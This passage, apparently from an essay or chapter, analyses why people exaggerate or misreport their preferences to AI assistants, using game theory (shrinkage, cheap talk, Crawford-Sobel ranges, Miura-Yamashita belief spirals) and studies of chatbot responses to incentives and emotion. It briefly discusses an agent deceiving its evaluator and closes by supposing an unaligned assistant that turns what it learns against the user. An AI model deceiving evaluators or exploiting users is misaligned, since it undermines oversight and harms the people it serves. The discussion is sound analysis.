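| Model that imitates and plans ahead | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The reward-seeking model, which comes closest to assuming near-perfect rationality, predicted people's behaviour poorly. The imitating model predicted single moves best, but its small errors added up, and it built much less than people do. Assistants trained with models that both imitated and planned were generally the best, although these models were slightly worse at predicting moves. This fits Milli and Dragan's point that the best predictor isn't always the best basis for an assistant. Real players rated the final assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained mainly to imitate people.

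The researchers could fit and check these models because they gave each builder a blueprint of the house, and so knew θ for every recording. A developer who records people at work outside an experiment sees what they say and do, but has no independent record of what they want.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game without a fixed signal model, in which the person and the assistant start with no common language and develop one as they play. The person rarely changes their way of signalling, while the assistant sees how well its action turned out after each round and keeps adjusting. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The guarantee requires the person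 to follow an algorithm too, so it gives people at most a rule of thumb, to keep their signals steady while an assistant is learning them.

### Training people to fit the model

A developer can also leave the signal model unchanged and teach people to signal in the way it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a delivery game in which a van loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values and then compared pairs of short paths. One common signal model assumes that people prefer the path that collects more points. Another assumes that they prefer the path with the better decisions, so they would choose a van that heads straight for its destination over one that takes a detour to pick up coins.

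When the screen displayed each path's score under one of these models, people's answers moved significantly towards that model. A developer couldn't calculate the scores without already knowing the rewards, so the researchers also taught people to work them out, with ten people in each group. Each group's answers moved significantly towards the model it was taught. An algorithm then learned better rewards from people taught the decision model than from untrained people, but worse rewards from people taught the points model. The researchers attributed the worse result to the difficulty of telling different rewards apart under the points model.

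Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards the points model, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question designed to produce one pattern of answers significantly strengthened a different one.

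This training gives everyone the same code, which the developer knows, unlike a private correction for a thermostat's faults. Nobody has to misreport or distort the meaning of other people's answers. But the training takes effort. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the delivery game and then had them judge paths in a new game with a spaceship, training in the points model carried over but training in the decision model did not, probably because the calculations had tired people. Even so, untrained people's answers in the new game fitted the decision model better than trained people's answers fitted the points model. Where people already signal consistently, it may be easier to build the assistant around that than to retrain its users.

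## Exaggerating to outweigh what the assistant already believes

An assistant can understand what a person is asking for and still not do it, because it weighs their report against what it already believes. A person who knows this may exaggerate so that their report outweighs those beliefs. This may lead the assistant to the right answer when the beliefs are about the person's tastes. It can do more harm when they are about the world, because the person then gets their way by giving the assistant a false idea of what they value, and the assistant may act on that idea long afterwards.

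### A prior about tastes

Suppose the assistant that books trips asks how much a quiet hotel room matters to the person, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average user is at 50, and people often answer such questions carelessly, so the assistant compromises between the report r and the prior mean m:

estimate = w·r + (1 − w)·m

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls every report towards the mean. If people's tastes and their reporting errors both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the weight:

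w = variance of tastes / (variance of tastes + variance of errors)

With a variance of 150 for tastes and 100 for errors, w is 0.6. A person whose true θ is 80 and who says so gets 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68, and ends up in a noisier hotel than they wanted. If they say 100, they get 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. In general, the report that produces θ is

r = m + (θ − m)/w

so this person has to stretch their distance from the average by two thirds.

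This is a compensating misreport and not a lie, as with the thermostat that lowered every request. Unlike that thermostat, this assistant may have a good signal model. If its users' errors have a variance of 100, shrinkage gives the smallest average squared error. But this person answered carefully, and the assistant can't tell careful answers from careless ones.

The formula calls for a report of 100, the top of the scale, when θ is 80, so everyone from 80 up says 100 and gets 80. Someone at 95 still does better than the 77 they would get by telling the truth, but the assistant can no longer distinguish them from someone at 80. If the hotel then offers an expensive room at the back that only people above 90 would want, the assistant doesn't know whether to take it.

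Honest people can also give their answer more weight by repeating it. If the assistant treats the errors in separate answers as independent, a person who says 80 twice gets 72.5, and one who says it five times gets 76.5. Giving a reason is quicker. Suppose light sleepers average 75 on this scale, with the same spread as everyone else. A person who mentions that they sleep lightly and then says 80 once gets 78.

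Exaggerating by the right amount also requires the person to know m and w. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which tested how much compensation chatbots would accept on a user's behalf for inconvenience, suggests that these are hard to know. Switching the prompt from English to another language raised the amount in all but two cases, by up to a hundredfold, and differences in the cost of living did not clearly explain the pattern. Someone who had worked out how far to exaggerate in English would have to work it out again in another language.

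### When the person is as unsure as the assistant assumes

The person at 80 gained by exaggerating because they knew θ. Suppose instead that 80 is only a hunch, formed after a few nights in hotels, with the error variance of 100 that the assistant assumes. The person agrees that tastes vary around 50 with a variance of 150, and has no other reason to think themselves unusual.

Their own best estimate of θ is then 68, for the same reason as the assistant's. At a setting of 68, their expected discomfort, measured as the squared distance from θ, is 60, which is the uncertainty that remains after the hunch. If they exaggerate by saying 100 and get 80, their expected discomfort more than triples, to 60 + 12² = 204.

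The same holds for any other hunch. Honesty is best if the person and the assistant draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, as with the traveller who was still learning whether they liked night trains.

Many people fall in between. If the person's hunch has an error variance of only 25, their best estimate is about 76, and they should report about 93. So people have a reason to exaggerate only to the extent that they know themselves better than the assistant assumes. Someone who reports 100 after one bad night in a hotel is probably exaggerating more than that.

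### Phantom voters

A weight of 0.6 has the same effect as an election in which the person casts three ballots, two other voters always say 50, and the average wins:

(3 × 80 + 2 × 50) / 5 = 68

The person is in much the same position as the office worker who reported 16 °C to outweigh a colleague, except that they are outweighing the assistant's existing beliefs rather than other people's votes, so nobody is harmed or retaliates.

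Economists have studied imaginary voters of this kind. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) describes a large class of rules, found by Hervé Moulin, that nobody can manipulate when preferences have a single peak, like the median rule for the shared office. These rules add some fixed ballots, which Moulin called phantom votes, to the real ones and choose the median of them all. The paper also gives a simple test for whether a rule is safe from manipulation. When a voter switches from their true favourite to another ballot, the result must stay where it is or move further from that favourite on the same side. Averaging fails the test, because a voter whose favourite is 80 can move the result from 68 to 80 by voting 100.

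With one voter and phantoms at 20 and 80, the median is the voter's report if it falls between 20 and 80, and the nearer phantom otherwise. A voter who prefers 95 gets 80 and can't improve on it, so they might as well report 95.

When users exaggerate as well as they can, the averaging assistant produces the same results as the median rule. People who want a value between 20 and 80 get exactly that, and those who want more than 80 get 80. The median rule is the honest counterpart that the revelation principle guarantees, like the keypad that added two degrees for the office worker. But under the median rule, someone who wants 95 reports 95 instead of 100, so the assistant can tell whether to take the room at the back.

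It still gives the person at 95 less quiet than they want. Moulin proved in 1980 that an efficient rule, one that never picks an option when everyone would prefer another, must have fewer phantoms than real voters, so with one voter it can have none. If the person knows θ and can state it, the only efficient rule in this class is to do what they ask. A prior about tastes helps when people are careless or unsure, but otherwise it hinders the assistant from giving them what they want.

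### The same values, different odds

Suppose the assistant knows the person's preferences exactly but disagrees with them about the facts. The person has a flight to catch, and missing it would cost them €1,000. Leaving early removes that risk but costs them €60 in lost work. The assistant thinks leaving late carries a 2 per cent risk of missing the flight, so it expects a loss of €20 and books the late taxi. The person thinks the risk is 20 per cent, which makes the expected loss €200, so they want to leave early.

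They can get the early start by claiming that a missed flight would cost them €4,000. The assistant multiplies this by 2 per cent, gets €80, and decides that leaving early is worth the €60. Any claim above €3,000 would work.

On a later trip, everyone agrees that the risk is 2 per cent. The airline offers a flexible ticket for €70 that covers the whole loss from a missed flight. It is worth €20 to the person, but the assistant still believes that they would lose €4,000, so it values the ticket at €80 and buys it. The person has wasted €50. Three such tickets would waste €150, which is more than the €140 that the lie gained them on the first trip by their own estimate. If the assistant was right about the first trip, they lost €40 there as well.

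The one-person proof fails here because the assistant's probabilities, q, differ from the person's, p, even though their utilities are identical. After a truthful report, the assistant chooses the action with the highest expected utility under q, but the person judges actions by their expected utility under p and may prefer a different one.

The false €4,000 is a lie, unlike the exaggerated need for quiet. The person needs the assistant to keep believing it, because the assistant would book the late taxi again if it learned the true figure.

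Even an honest person can mislead the assistant in this situation. Suppose they order an early departure. If the assistant assumes they share its 2 per cent estimate of the risk, it will infer that a missed flight would cost them more than €3,000. It then buys the flexible ticket for the next trip, although the person never named a false figure. To avoid this, the assistant has to consider that the person may have given the order because they think the risk is higher.

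### An evaluator with a different prior

This motive for lying came up in the discussion of a forum post, *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, which describes an agent that learns what to value from an evaluator's rewards. The agent and the evaluator see the same actions, observations and rewards. The agent assumes that the evaluator has a utility function and a prior about the state of the world. It also assumes that the evaluator updates this prior by Bayes' rule and bases the rewards on the resulting beliefs. The agent tries to maximise the evaluator's utility in the true state of the world, and uses the rewards only as evidence about the utility function. The post conjectures that such an agent would not try to deceive the evaluator, because it learns more about the utility function from rewards when the evaluator knows the state of the world.

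In a toy example from the comments, the states are numbered from 0 to 10, and the evaluator is equally likely to value high numbers or dislike them. One optimal plan for the agent is to try state 5, then go to 10 if the reward is positive and to 0 if it is negative. A single false reward would send the agent to the wrong end of the scale.

A reader then asked about the reverse case, in which the evaluator deceives the agent. The agent does what is best according to its own prior. An evaluator with a different prior would therefore give whatever rewards led the agent to do what the evaluator thought best, rather than the rewards the agent expects. So the evaluator has an incentive to deceive the agent about their prior, their utility function or both.

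The respondent agreed that this seemed correct, and also doubted that a general assistance game has any pair of strategies in which each player responds optimally to the other. However, if the messages and actions are finite in number and the players may randomise, Nash's theorem guarantees such a pair even when their priors differ, though the assistant may ignore what the person says in that pair. The respondent didn't think any of this was a big problem. They wrote that a human evaluator would be wise to report utility honestly and not to assume that they know something the AI doesn't.

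### When to defer

This is good advice if the assistant has seen everything the person has. The 2 per cent might come from thousands of trips to this airport at this hour, and the 20 per cent from a vivid memory of one missed flight. In that case, a person who lies to get an early start pays €60 to avoid an expected loss of €20.

But the person may know something the assistant doesn't. Suppose they have just seen a notice that the road to the airport is closed, and such closures are twelve times as likely on days when starting late would mean missing the flight as on days when it wouldn't. Bayes' rule turns odds of 2 to 98 into 24 to 98, a probability of about 20 per cent. The person's estimate is right, but they still have no need to lie. Once they mention the closure, the assistant reaches the same estimate and books the early taxi, and it still knows that a missed flight costs €1,000.

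An uneasy feeling is harder to deal with. Someone who has travelled the route for years may sense that the traffic is bad without being able to say why. Let c be the probability that their 20 per cent estimate is right and the assistant's 2 per cent is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.02 + 0.18c, and leaving early is worthwhile when this is above 6 per cent, or when c is above two ninths. So the person should leave early even if there is only a 23 per cent chance that they know better, because missing a flight is so much worse than starting early.

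The advice on the forum leaves this out, but the calculation doesn't justify lying either, because an assistant that heard "I think it's 20 per cent" and gave that judgement a 23 per cent chance of being right would leave early for the same reason.

The disagreement is evidence for both of them. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. If the person stays at 20 per cent after hearing the assistant's 2, and the assistant stays at 2 after hearing the person's 20, then either they started from different assumptions or at least one of them is not learning from the other as Bayes' rule requires. Experience can settle which figure is right. If a late start would have caught the plane on each of ten trips, that record is about 7.6 times as likely if the risk of missing it is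 2 per cent as if it is 20. A person who first thought the two figures equally likely should now be 88 per cent sure of the assistant's.

### Reporting beliefs and preferences separately

The lie about the €4,000 did lasting harm because the person put a belief about one trip into a number the assistant uses for every trip. They could have said that missing the flight would cost them €1,000 and that they thought they had a one in five chance of missing it. The assistant could then have stored the cost for later trips and used the probability only for this flight. The usual assistance game doesn't include a separate probability estimate from the person, because it assumes that both players start from the same prior.

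Separate reports don't remove every reason to exaggerate. Suppose the assistant applies the shrinkage formula to the person's probability, giving it a weight of only 0.1. If the person truthfully reports 20 per cent, the assistant puts the risk at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 per cent and leaves late. If the person claims 60 per cent, the assistant's estimate rises to 7.8 per cent and it leaves early.

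But events can test a claim about probability. Suppose the assistant keeps a score for the person and adds a penalty of (1 − r)² when the predicted event happens and r² when it doesn't, where r is the probability they reported. If they really believe that the probability is p, they expect a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

which is smallest when r = p. A person who believes 20 per cent and says so expects a penalty of 0.16, and one who believes 20 but says 60 expects 0.32. The assistant needs no fines to make this matter. It can give more weight to people with low scores, so exaggerating today costs the person influence on later trips. There is a practical catch, because after an early start nobody finds out directly whether a late one would have missed the flight. The traffic and the queue at security will usually give a fair idea.

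The assistant has no comparable way to check a person's claim that a missed flight would cost them €4,000 unless they miss one, and even then only they know how bad it was.

### What an assistant can do about inflated reports

If an assistant knows how much people inflate their reports, it can undo the inflation, for example by dividing reported losses by four when everyone multiplies theirs by four. Inflation of unknown size is harder to correct, because it makes honest people with unusual preferences look like exaggerators with ordinary ones.

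Suppose that everybody at the hotel now knows their own taste exactly. Half of them report it honestly, and the other half, out of habit, exaggerate its distance from 50 by two thirds. Someone who reports 80 may be honest, or may have a true taste of 68 and be exaggerating. With tastes spread around 50 as before, people at 68 are nearly seven times as common as people at 80. Exaggerating also spreads the reports more thinly over the scale, which lowers the odds that this person is exaggerating to about four to one. The assistant's best estimate is therefore 70.4, so an honest person at 80 gets almost ten points less quiet than they asked for. This gives them a reason to exaggerate too, which can start a spiral of exaggeration and discounting.

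The assistant can prevent some exaggeration by asking questions that leave less room for it. It can give the person 100 points to divide between quiet, location, price and breakfast, so they can only add points to one by taking them from another. Or it can ask whether they would pay €30 a night more for a quiet room, since a person who says yes without meaning it will be charged the extra €30.

The assistant can also compare reports with one another. Multiplying every cost by the same factor doesn't help the traveller. If they quadruple the costs of both the early start and the missed flight, the assistant weighs an expected loss of €80 against €240 and still chooses the late start. To get their way, they have to inflate only the cost of the missed flight, which can contradict their earlier choices. Suppose that last month they turned down the €70 flexible ticket when they too thought the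 risk was 2 per cent. At that risk, the ticket is worth buying for anyone who stands to lose more than €3,500, so someone who stood to lose €4,000 would have bought it. The assistant should then suspect that it and the traveller disagree about the odds, and ask how likely they think they are to miss the flight.

### Do overstated stakes change a chatbot's answers?

Some people overstate the stakes to chatbots in the hope of better work, for example by promising a tip. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 23 models and eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Some prompts offered money for each correct answer, but the offers had no detectable effect. The models had no room to improve at adding, which they all did perfectly without an offer, but their average accuracy at counting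 zeros was only 27 per cent.

Promising a model an outcome it prefers, instead of money, may not improve its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries, and ranked the outcomes for each model. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged best. Work done for a high-ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one in 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

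Explicit exhortation did help. When Zhou and Ackerman told the model that the competition was important and that it had to do well, its work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with work done without that passage. The passage combined a claim about the stakes with a demand for good work, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. But calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, without any claim about the stakes. A person who wants a better essay can probably get one by asking for it, without inventing a reason.

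Expressing strong feelings does little for accuracy either. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put emotional sentences before questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 94.97 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems without these sentences and 95.07 per cent when the user sounded afraid. On medical questions, going from "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little further difference. The effects were larger but inconsistent on questions about social situations.

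An assistant has no reason to change its answer to a sum when the user sounds desperate, but good advice may depend on how much the person has to lose and how they feel. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) gave six commercial models the same facts with and without signs of distress. In one scenario, an office worker with about 500 followers and a side income of $75 a month wants to quit and write full-time. In the distressed version, they add that they can only breathe when they write. Distress made every model except Claude Opus more likely to endorse premature decisions like this one. Someone who exaggerates their despair so that a chatbot will take them seriously may therefore get encouragement that the facts don't justify.

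Raising the stakes can also make factual answers worse. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), models had to label people's details, such as their occupation, from texts that didn't always give them. The models could answer that they were unable to determine a detail. Without any incentive, they supplied an unsupported occupation 17.0 per cent of the time. This rose to 29.3 per cent when they were promised money for giving an answer, and to 25.7 per cent even when they were told that annotators with low accuracy would be removed. A person who claims that their job depends on the answer, hoping that the assistant will take more care, may get a guess instead of learning that the text doesn't give the answer.

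## When interests are close but not known to be identical

The traveller and the assistant wanted the same things but disagreed about the odds. An assistant may also have an objective that differs slightly from the person's. A thermostat may give some weight to the heating bill, and a chatbot's developers may want it to be a little more cautious than its users would like. A small difference generally does little harm if both sides know how large it is, but this may not be true if they know only that it is small.

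### A small bias that both sides know

The thermostat's settings run from 0 (20 °C) to 1 (30 °C). Let θ be the setting the thermostat would choose if it knew the person's tastes. The thermostat counts the heating bill, so the person wants a slightly higher setting, θ + b, where b is the bias. Both sides know b, but only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual setting and its ideal setting. This is the standard example of the model that Crawford and Sobel (1982) introduced in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

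Suppose b is 0.05, or half a degree, and the thermostat treats the person's report as true. A person whose θ is 0.40 wants 24.5 °C, and gets it by reporting 0.45. If the thermostat learns to subtract 0.05, the person reports 0.50. Exact reports can't last, because whatever the thermostat subtracts, the person gains by adding a little more.

Vague reports can survive. If the person says only which of a few ranges θ falls in, the smallest possible exaggeration is to claim the next range up, and that may heat the room far beyond what they want. The ranges have to be long enough that nobody gains by doing this. When the thermostat learns that θ lies between two cutoffs, it chooses the midpoint. A person exactly at the cutoff tₙ must be indifferent between the midpoint below and the midpoint above, so their favourite setting, tₙ + b, has to be halfway between the two:

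tₙ + b − (tₙ₋₁ + tₙ)/2 = (tₙ + tₙ₊₁)/2 − (tₙ + b)

Rearranging gives

tₙ₊₁ − tₙ = (tₙ − tₙ₋₁) + 4b

so each range is longer than the one below it by 4b. Low reports are more precise because a person who wants extra heat has little reason to understate θ.

With b at 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the one before. If the first of three ranges has length x, their total length is 3x + 0.6. The scale has length 1, so x is about 0.13 and the cutoffs are near 0.13 and 0.47. Four ranges would require 4x + 1.2 = 1, which is impossible for a positive x. The person can therefore convey at most three messages: below 21.3 °C, between 21.3 and 24.7 °C, or above 24.7 °C. The thermostat responds with 20.7, 23 or 27.3 °C, respectively.

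Crawford and Sobel proved for a much wider class of preferences that every equilibrium consists of ranges like these. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it.

The vagueness hurts both sides. The average squared error is 1.59 squared degrees, compared with 8.33 if the person says nothing. The bias adds 0.25 to the person's own loss, bringing it to 1.84. The person would be better off unable to lie, because if they could commit to reporting θ exactly, their loss would be only 0.25.

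The damage shrinks with the bias, though rather slowly:

| Bias | Most messages possible | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 °C | 1 | 2.9 °C |
| 0.5 °C | 3 | 1.3 °C |
| 0.1 °C | 7 | 0.6 °C |
| 0.01 °C | 22 | 0.2 °C |

When the bias b is small, the average squared error on the scale from 0 to 1 is about b/3, so the typical error is roughly proportional to the square root of the bias. Reducing the bias from 0.5 to 0.01 degrees, a factor of fifty, makes the typical error only about seven times smaller.

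Sometimes a small bias does no harm. If everyone's θ were a whole number of degrees, a person with a bias of less than half a degree would report it truthfully, because even the smallest lie would overshoot by more than the bias. The smoker with a mild craving was honest for the same reason. Wolitzky points out that this no longer holds if the possible values of θ are close enough together.

The two sides may also disagree about which errors are worse. Suppose the person and the thermostat have the same ideal setting for every θ, but the person minds a degree too cold twice as much as a degree too warm, while the thermostat treats the two errors alike. *Skewed Information Transmission* (Dilmé, 2018) shows that when the person communicates in ranges, each range is twice as long as the one below it, so the top range covers at least half the scale. Telling the exact truth is also an equilibrium,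 because it leads to the setting both like best. But any doubt the person has about θ, however slight, rules out that equilibrium and leaves communication coarse. An assistant can therefore share a person's goals and still get vague answers if it doesn't share their view of which errors are worse.

The thermostat with the half-degree bias can reduce its loss by letting the person choose the temperature. The person then truthfully asks for 24.5 °C and gets it, and the thermostat's loss is 0.25 instead of 1.59. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, cites a result by Wouter Dessein that a decision-maker does better to hand over the decision than to rely on cheap talk unless the conflict of interest is large. But this works only if the thermostat is bound to obey. If it could reconsider, it would infer from "24.5" that θ is 24 °C and set that, and the person would start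 exaggerating again.

### The recommendation letter

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the bias b is common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. People are seldom in that position with an assistant. Someone may be confident that its objective is very close to their own without knowing exactly how close, or what it assumes about them.

Miura and Yamashita (2018), in *Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication*, use a recommendation letter to show what can go wrong. A sincere writer who expects the employer to take the letter at face value calls the candidate "very good". A sincere writer who expects the employer to discount the praise writes "extremely good", so that the employer will conclude "very good". But an employer who expects this has a reason to discount more heavily, which gives the writer a reason to inflate further.

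Two kinds of disagreement drive the spiral. Employers interpret the same words differently (*divergent interpretation*, in Miura and Yamashita's terms), and writers differ in how they expect an employer to react (*divergent prediction*). Each worsens the other, because exaggeration makes it less clear what words mean, and that leaves more room to disagree about both the meaning and the employer's reaction.

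Suppose letters score candidates on a scale with no top or bottom, and the candidate deserves 70. It is common knowledge that the writer's bias is at most one point in either direction. If both sides take it for granted that there is no bias, the writer puts 70 and the employer believes it. But an employer who thinks that the writer wants one point too many, and expects to be believed, subtracts a point. A writer who does want an extra point, and foresees the subtraction, puts 72. An employer who foresees that subtracts two. Each further step adds a point to both the exaggeration and the discount.

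This does no harm if the employer's discount matches the writer's inflation, but the employer misjudges the candidate when the two are at different steps. An employer at the tenth step reads an honest 70 as 60. Even an unbiased writer who expects a ten-point discount will put 80 for a candidate who merits 70, and an employer who takes letters at face value will then overrate the candidate by ten points. Most of the exaggeration in this spiral is compensating misreporting rather than lying, because at most one of the ten extra points serves the writer's own bias and the rest offset the discount the writer expects.

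Suppose it is common knowledge that the bias is within some limit, however small. Miura and Yamashita prove in their Theorem 1 that, for some structure of beliefs about the bias, about the other side's beliefs, and so on, there is an equilibrium in which people communicate truthfully whenever both sides commonly believe that the bias is zero. They also prove that, under those beliefs, any action can occur in any state in every such equilibrium, so the employer might give a candidate who deserves 70 a rating of 7 or 7,000.

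The proof builds up the beliefs in steps, as in the example. If the bias is at most ε, an employer at step k who reads a letter with the number θ may settle on anything from θ − kε to θ + kε. There is no last step, so this range grows without limit.

A person can have a reason to misreport their preferences to an assistant even when neither suspects the other of being hostile. An aligned thermostat might discount requests because it thinks people ask for slightly too much, and a person who expects this might ask for more than they want. Their interests could be identical, but the person still has a reason to misreport because this is not common knowledge.

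### How likely is the spiral?

Theorem 1 shows which actions are possible but gives no probabilities. It also drops the usual assumption of a *common prior*, which is that all the players start from the same probabilities and their beliefs differ only because they have learned different things. Without a common prior, there is no agreed figure for how often a writer at step zero meets an employer at step ten.

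Large errors also require many layers of beliefs about beliefs. If a thermostat's bias is at most a tenth of a degree, three layers produce an error of at most 0.3 degrees, and an error of ten degrees requires a hundred layers. Miura and Yamashita suggest reading the number of layers as distance from a situation in which zero bias is common knowledge, and not necessarily as a measure of how cleverly people reason. Even on that reading, someone has to hold the beliefs, and it's hard to imagine anyone holding a hundred layers of them.

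They also give a version with a common prior, which doesn't need such a hierarchy of beliefs. Suppose the bias is at most 0.1 points. In about nine cases out of ten, the writer has some bias, and the employer knows what it is and corrects for it. In one case in ten, the writer has none and the employer takes the letter at face value. In one case in a thousand, the writer is biased but the employer still takes the letter at face value.

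A writer who wants an extra 0.1 points then inflates the letter by 90. They think there is one chance in 900 that the employer will believe it, so the average gain is exactly the 0.1 points they want. Employers who know the bias subtract the 90. About one letter in a thousand misleads its reader, by up to 90 points.

If the limit on the bias falls to 0.01, only one letter in a million misleads the employer, but by up to 9,900 points. This smaller conflict of interest raises the employer's average squared error from 2.7 to about 33. Misunderstandings become about a thousand times rarer, but each is about 110 times bigger, so its squared error is about 12,000 times bigger.

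Miura and Yamashita call this result only suggestive. It relies on an unbounded scale on which the candidate is equally likely to be anywhere. By contrast, a dial that runs from 20 to 30 °C limits any error to ten degrees. The result also relies on squared losses, which give enormous weight to an absurd letter, even if it is one in a million. An employer who read that a candidate deserved 9,970 points would presumably check with the writer before acting on it.

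Both kinds of disagreement have to be present. Miura and Yamashita prove that if either is missing, the range of possible actions for each state is bounded. Under mild conditions, that range is also small on average when the bias is small, except in some improbable extreme states. They contrast this with Andreas Blume's 2018 result that a sufficiently small doubt about the other side's language does negligible harm when interests coincide, so doubt about motives seems more dangerous than doubt about language.

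The spiral requires both kinds of disagreement, so developers can prevent it by removing one. If every copy of an assistant interprets reports by the same rule, and people know the rule, nobody has to guess how much it will discount what they say. A person with a small bias then adds only that much to their report. If the assistant instead varies its discount according to how strategic it thinks each user is, people have to guess again.

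### When exaggeration has a price

So far, misreporting has carried no direct penalty. Kartik adds one that rises more and more steeply with the size of the misreport. It might come from audits, from the work of keeping a false story consistent, or from a dislike of lying, which several experiments have found in people.

Even a modest cost stops the spiral in the letter example. Suppose the writer wants d extra points, expects a discount of δ, and pays k times the square of their exaggeration x. They choose x to minimise

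(x − δ − d)² + kx²

which gives x = (δ + d)/(1 + k). When k is zero, each step adds the full bias, as before. When k is positive, the additions get smaller at each step, and the exaggeration never exceeds ε/k. With a limit of one point on the bias and k at 0.5, that is two points, however many layers of beliefs there are.

Costs of this kind also help when both sides know the bias. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) shows that on a scale with no upper end there can be an equilibrium in which the listener learns θ exactly. If the scale has no lower end either, and losses and costs are squared, everyone exaggerates by b/k and the listener subtracts it. The person still bears the cost of lying, although the lie fools nobody. Reporting honestly would be worse for them, because an assistant that expects exaggeration would take an honest report to mean a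 lower θ.

When a scale has a maximum, people with high values of θ run out of room to exaggerate. Kartik (2008) finds equilibria in which people with low values reveal them exactly, while those with high values cluster at the highest reports. Reports approach the truth as the penalty for lying grows, but when it is almost zero they reveal only ranges of θ, as in Crawford and Sobel.

Even a very small cost of misreporting can be useful, because it helps determine which equilibrium people end up in. Cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the thermostat ignores every report and stays at 25 °C. A person with θ at the bottom of the scale, who wants 20.5 °C, would much rather reveal that preference. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, argues that if misreporting has any cost, the thermostat should treat an unexpectedly low report as truthful,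 so babbling can't last if a more informative equilibrium exists. In the thermostat example, only the three-message equilibrium survives.

In Bertomeu's *Private Languages* (2026), each speaker has a private *anchor*, the report they would make if they had nothing to gain, and incurs a penalty for departing from it. If people are rating how much they mind noise, the anchor might be the number that feels right, which could be 6 for one person and 8 for another with the same tastes. Under Bertomeu's assumptions, communication approaches full revelation as the penalty approaches zero, because people inflate their reports so much that the differences between anchors become trivial next to the differences in θ. If the penalty is exactly zero, however, the model returns to cheap talk.

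This precision can leave the speaker worse off. On an unlimited reporting scale, the total loss from inflating reports does not shrink to zero even when the loss per unit of inflation does. For the thermostat with the half-degree bias, Bertomeu's formula gives an average loss of 5 squared degrees. With the 0.25 from the bias, the person loses 5.25, nearly three times the 1.84 they lose with three vague messages. They would therefore prefer to stay vague, even though the thermostat learns almost everything from the precise reports. Bertomeu also finds that when anchored reports can be combined with cheap talk and misalignment is low enough, all parties prefer cheap talk alone. A developer whose assistant is nearly aligned should therefore hesitate before making its users justify every request.

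### Honest people and literal assistants

Some people tell the truth even when they could gain by exaggerating, and this too limits the spiral. Suppose a share h of letter writers are honest and the employer can't tell which. If the others inflate scores by x and all scores are equally likely beforehand, the employer's best estimate subtracts only (1 − h)x. The exaggeration then never exceeds ε/h. With one honest writer in five and a limit of one point on the bias, writers exaggerate by at most five points and employers subtract at most four. The honest writers' candidates can be underrated, since an employer may subtract four points from a score that nobody inflated.

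*Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) studies communication between speakers who may be honest and listeners who may be naive. The model produces exaggeration, scepticism and clustered messages. A sceptical listener may respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action, so a person who asks such an assistant for more heat could get less.

In *Naive audience and communication bias*, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) find that when the listener might be naive and believe everything, the speaker exaggerates and the listener's action is biased, but the information is more precise than in ordinary cheap talk. If a share q of thermostats take requests literally, a person with bias b who can't tell which kind they have exaggerates by b/q on an unlimited scale. With a bias of half a degree and one literal thermostat in ten, they ask for five degrees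 too much. The other nine thermostats correct for this, but the literal one overheats the room by five degrees.

If every thermostat is literal and the person knows it, q is 1 and they exaggerate by only half a degree. Literal thermostats do the most harm when they are rare, because people then inflate their requests to offset the discounting that most thermostats apply.

Kartik notes that in experiments people often reveal more than cheap-talk theory predicts. In a study by Sumers and colleagues, people advising a tourist about mushrooms likewise described them truthfully when exaggerating would have helped the tourist. If most people behave this way, an assistant with a small bias has more to lose by discounting their reports than by believing them.

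## What to tell an assistant whose alignment cannot be checked

The thermostat that took the heating bill into account aimed for a room half a degree cooler than the person wanted. A person may have more serious doubts about an assistant. It may favour the ticket seller, or its training may have gone wrong in a way nobody has noticed, and the person can't look inside it to find out.

Let p be the probability that the assistant is aligned. If it isn't, assume that it uses whatever it learns against the person. Compared with saying nothing, telling it something gains the person g if it is aligned and costs them h if it isn't. Disclosure is worthwhile on average when

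p·g > (1 − p)·h, which means p > h/(g + h).

The probability of alignment needed to justify speaking depends only on the ratio of harm to gain. If they are equal, the person should speak when the assistant is more likely than not to be aligned. If the harm is nine times the gain, the probability has to be above 0.9.

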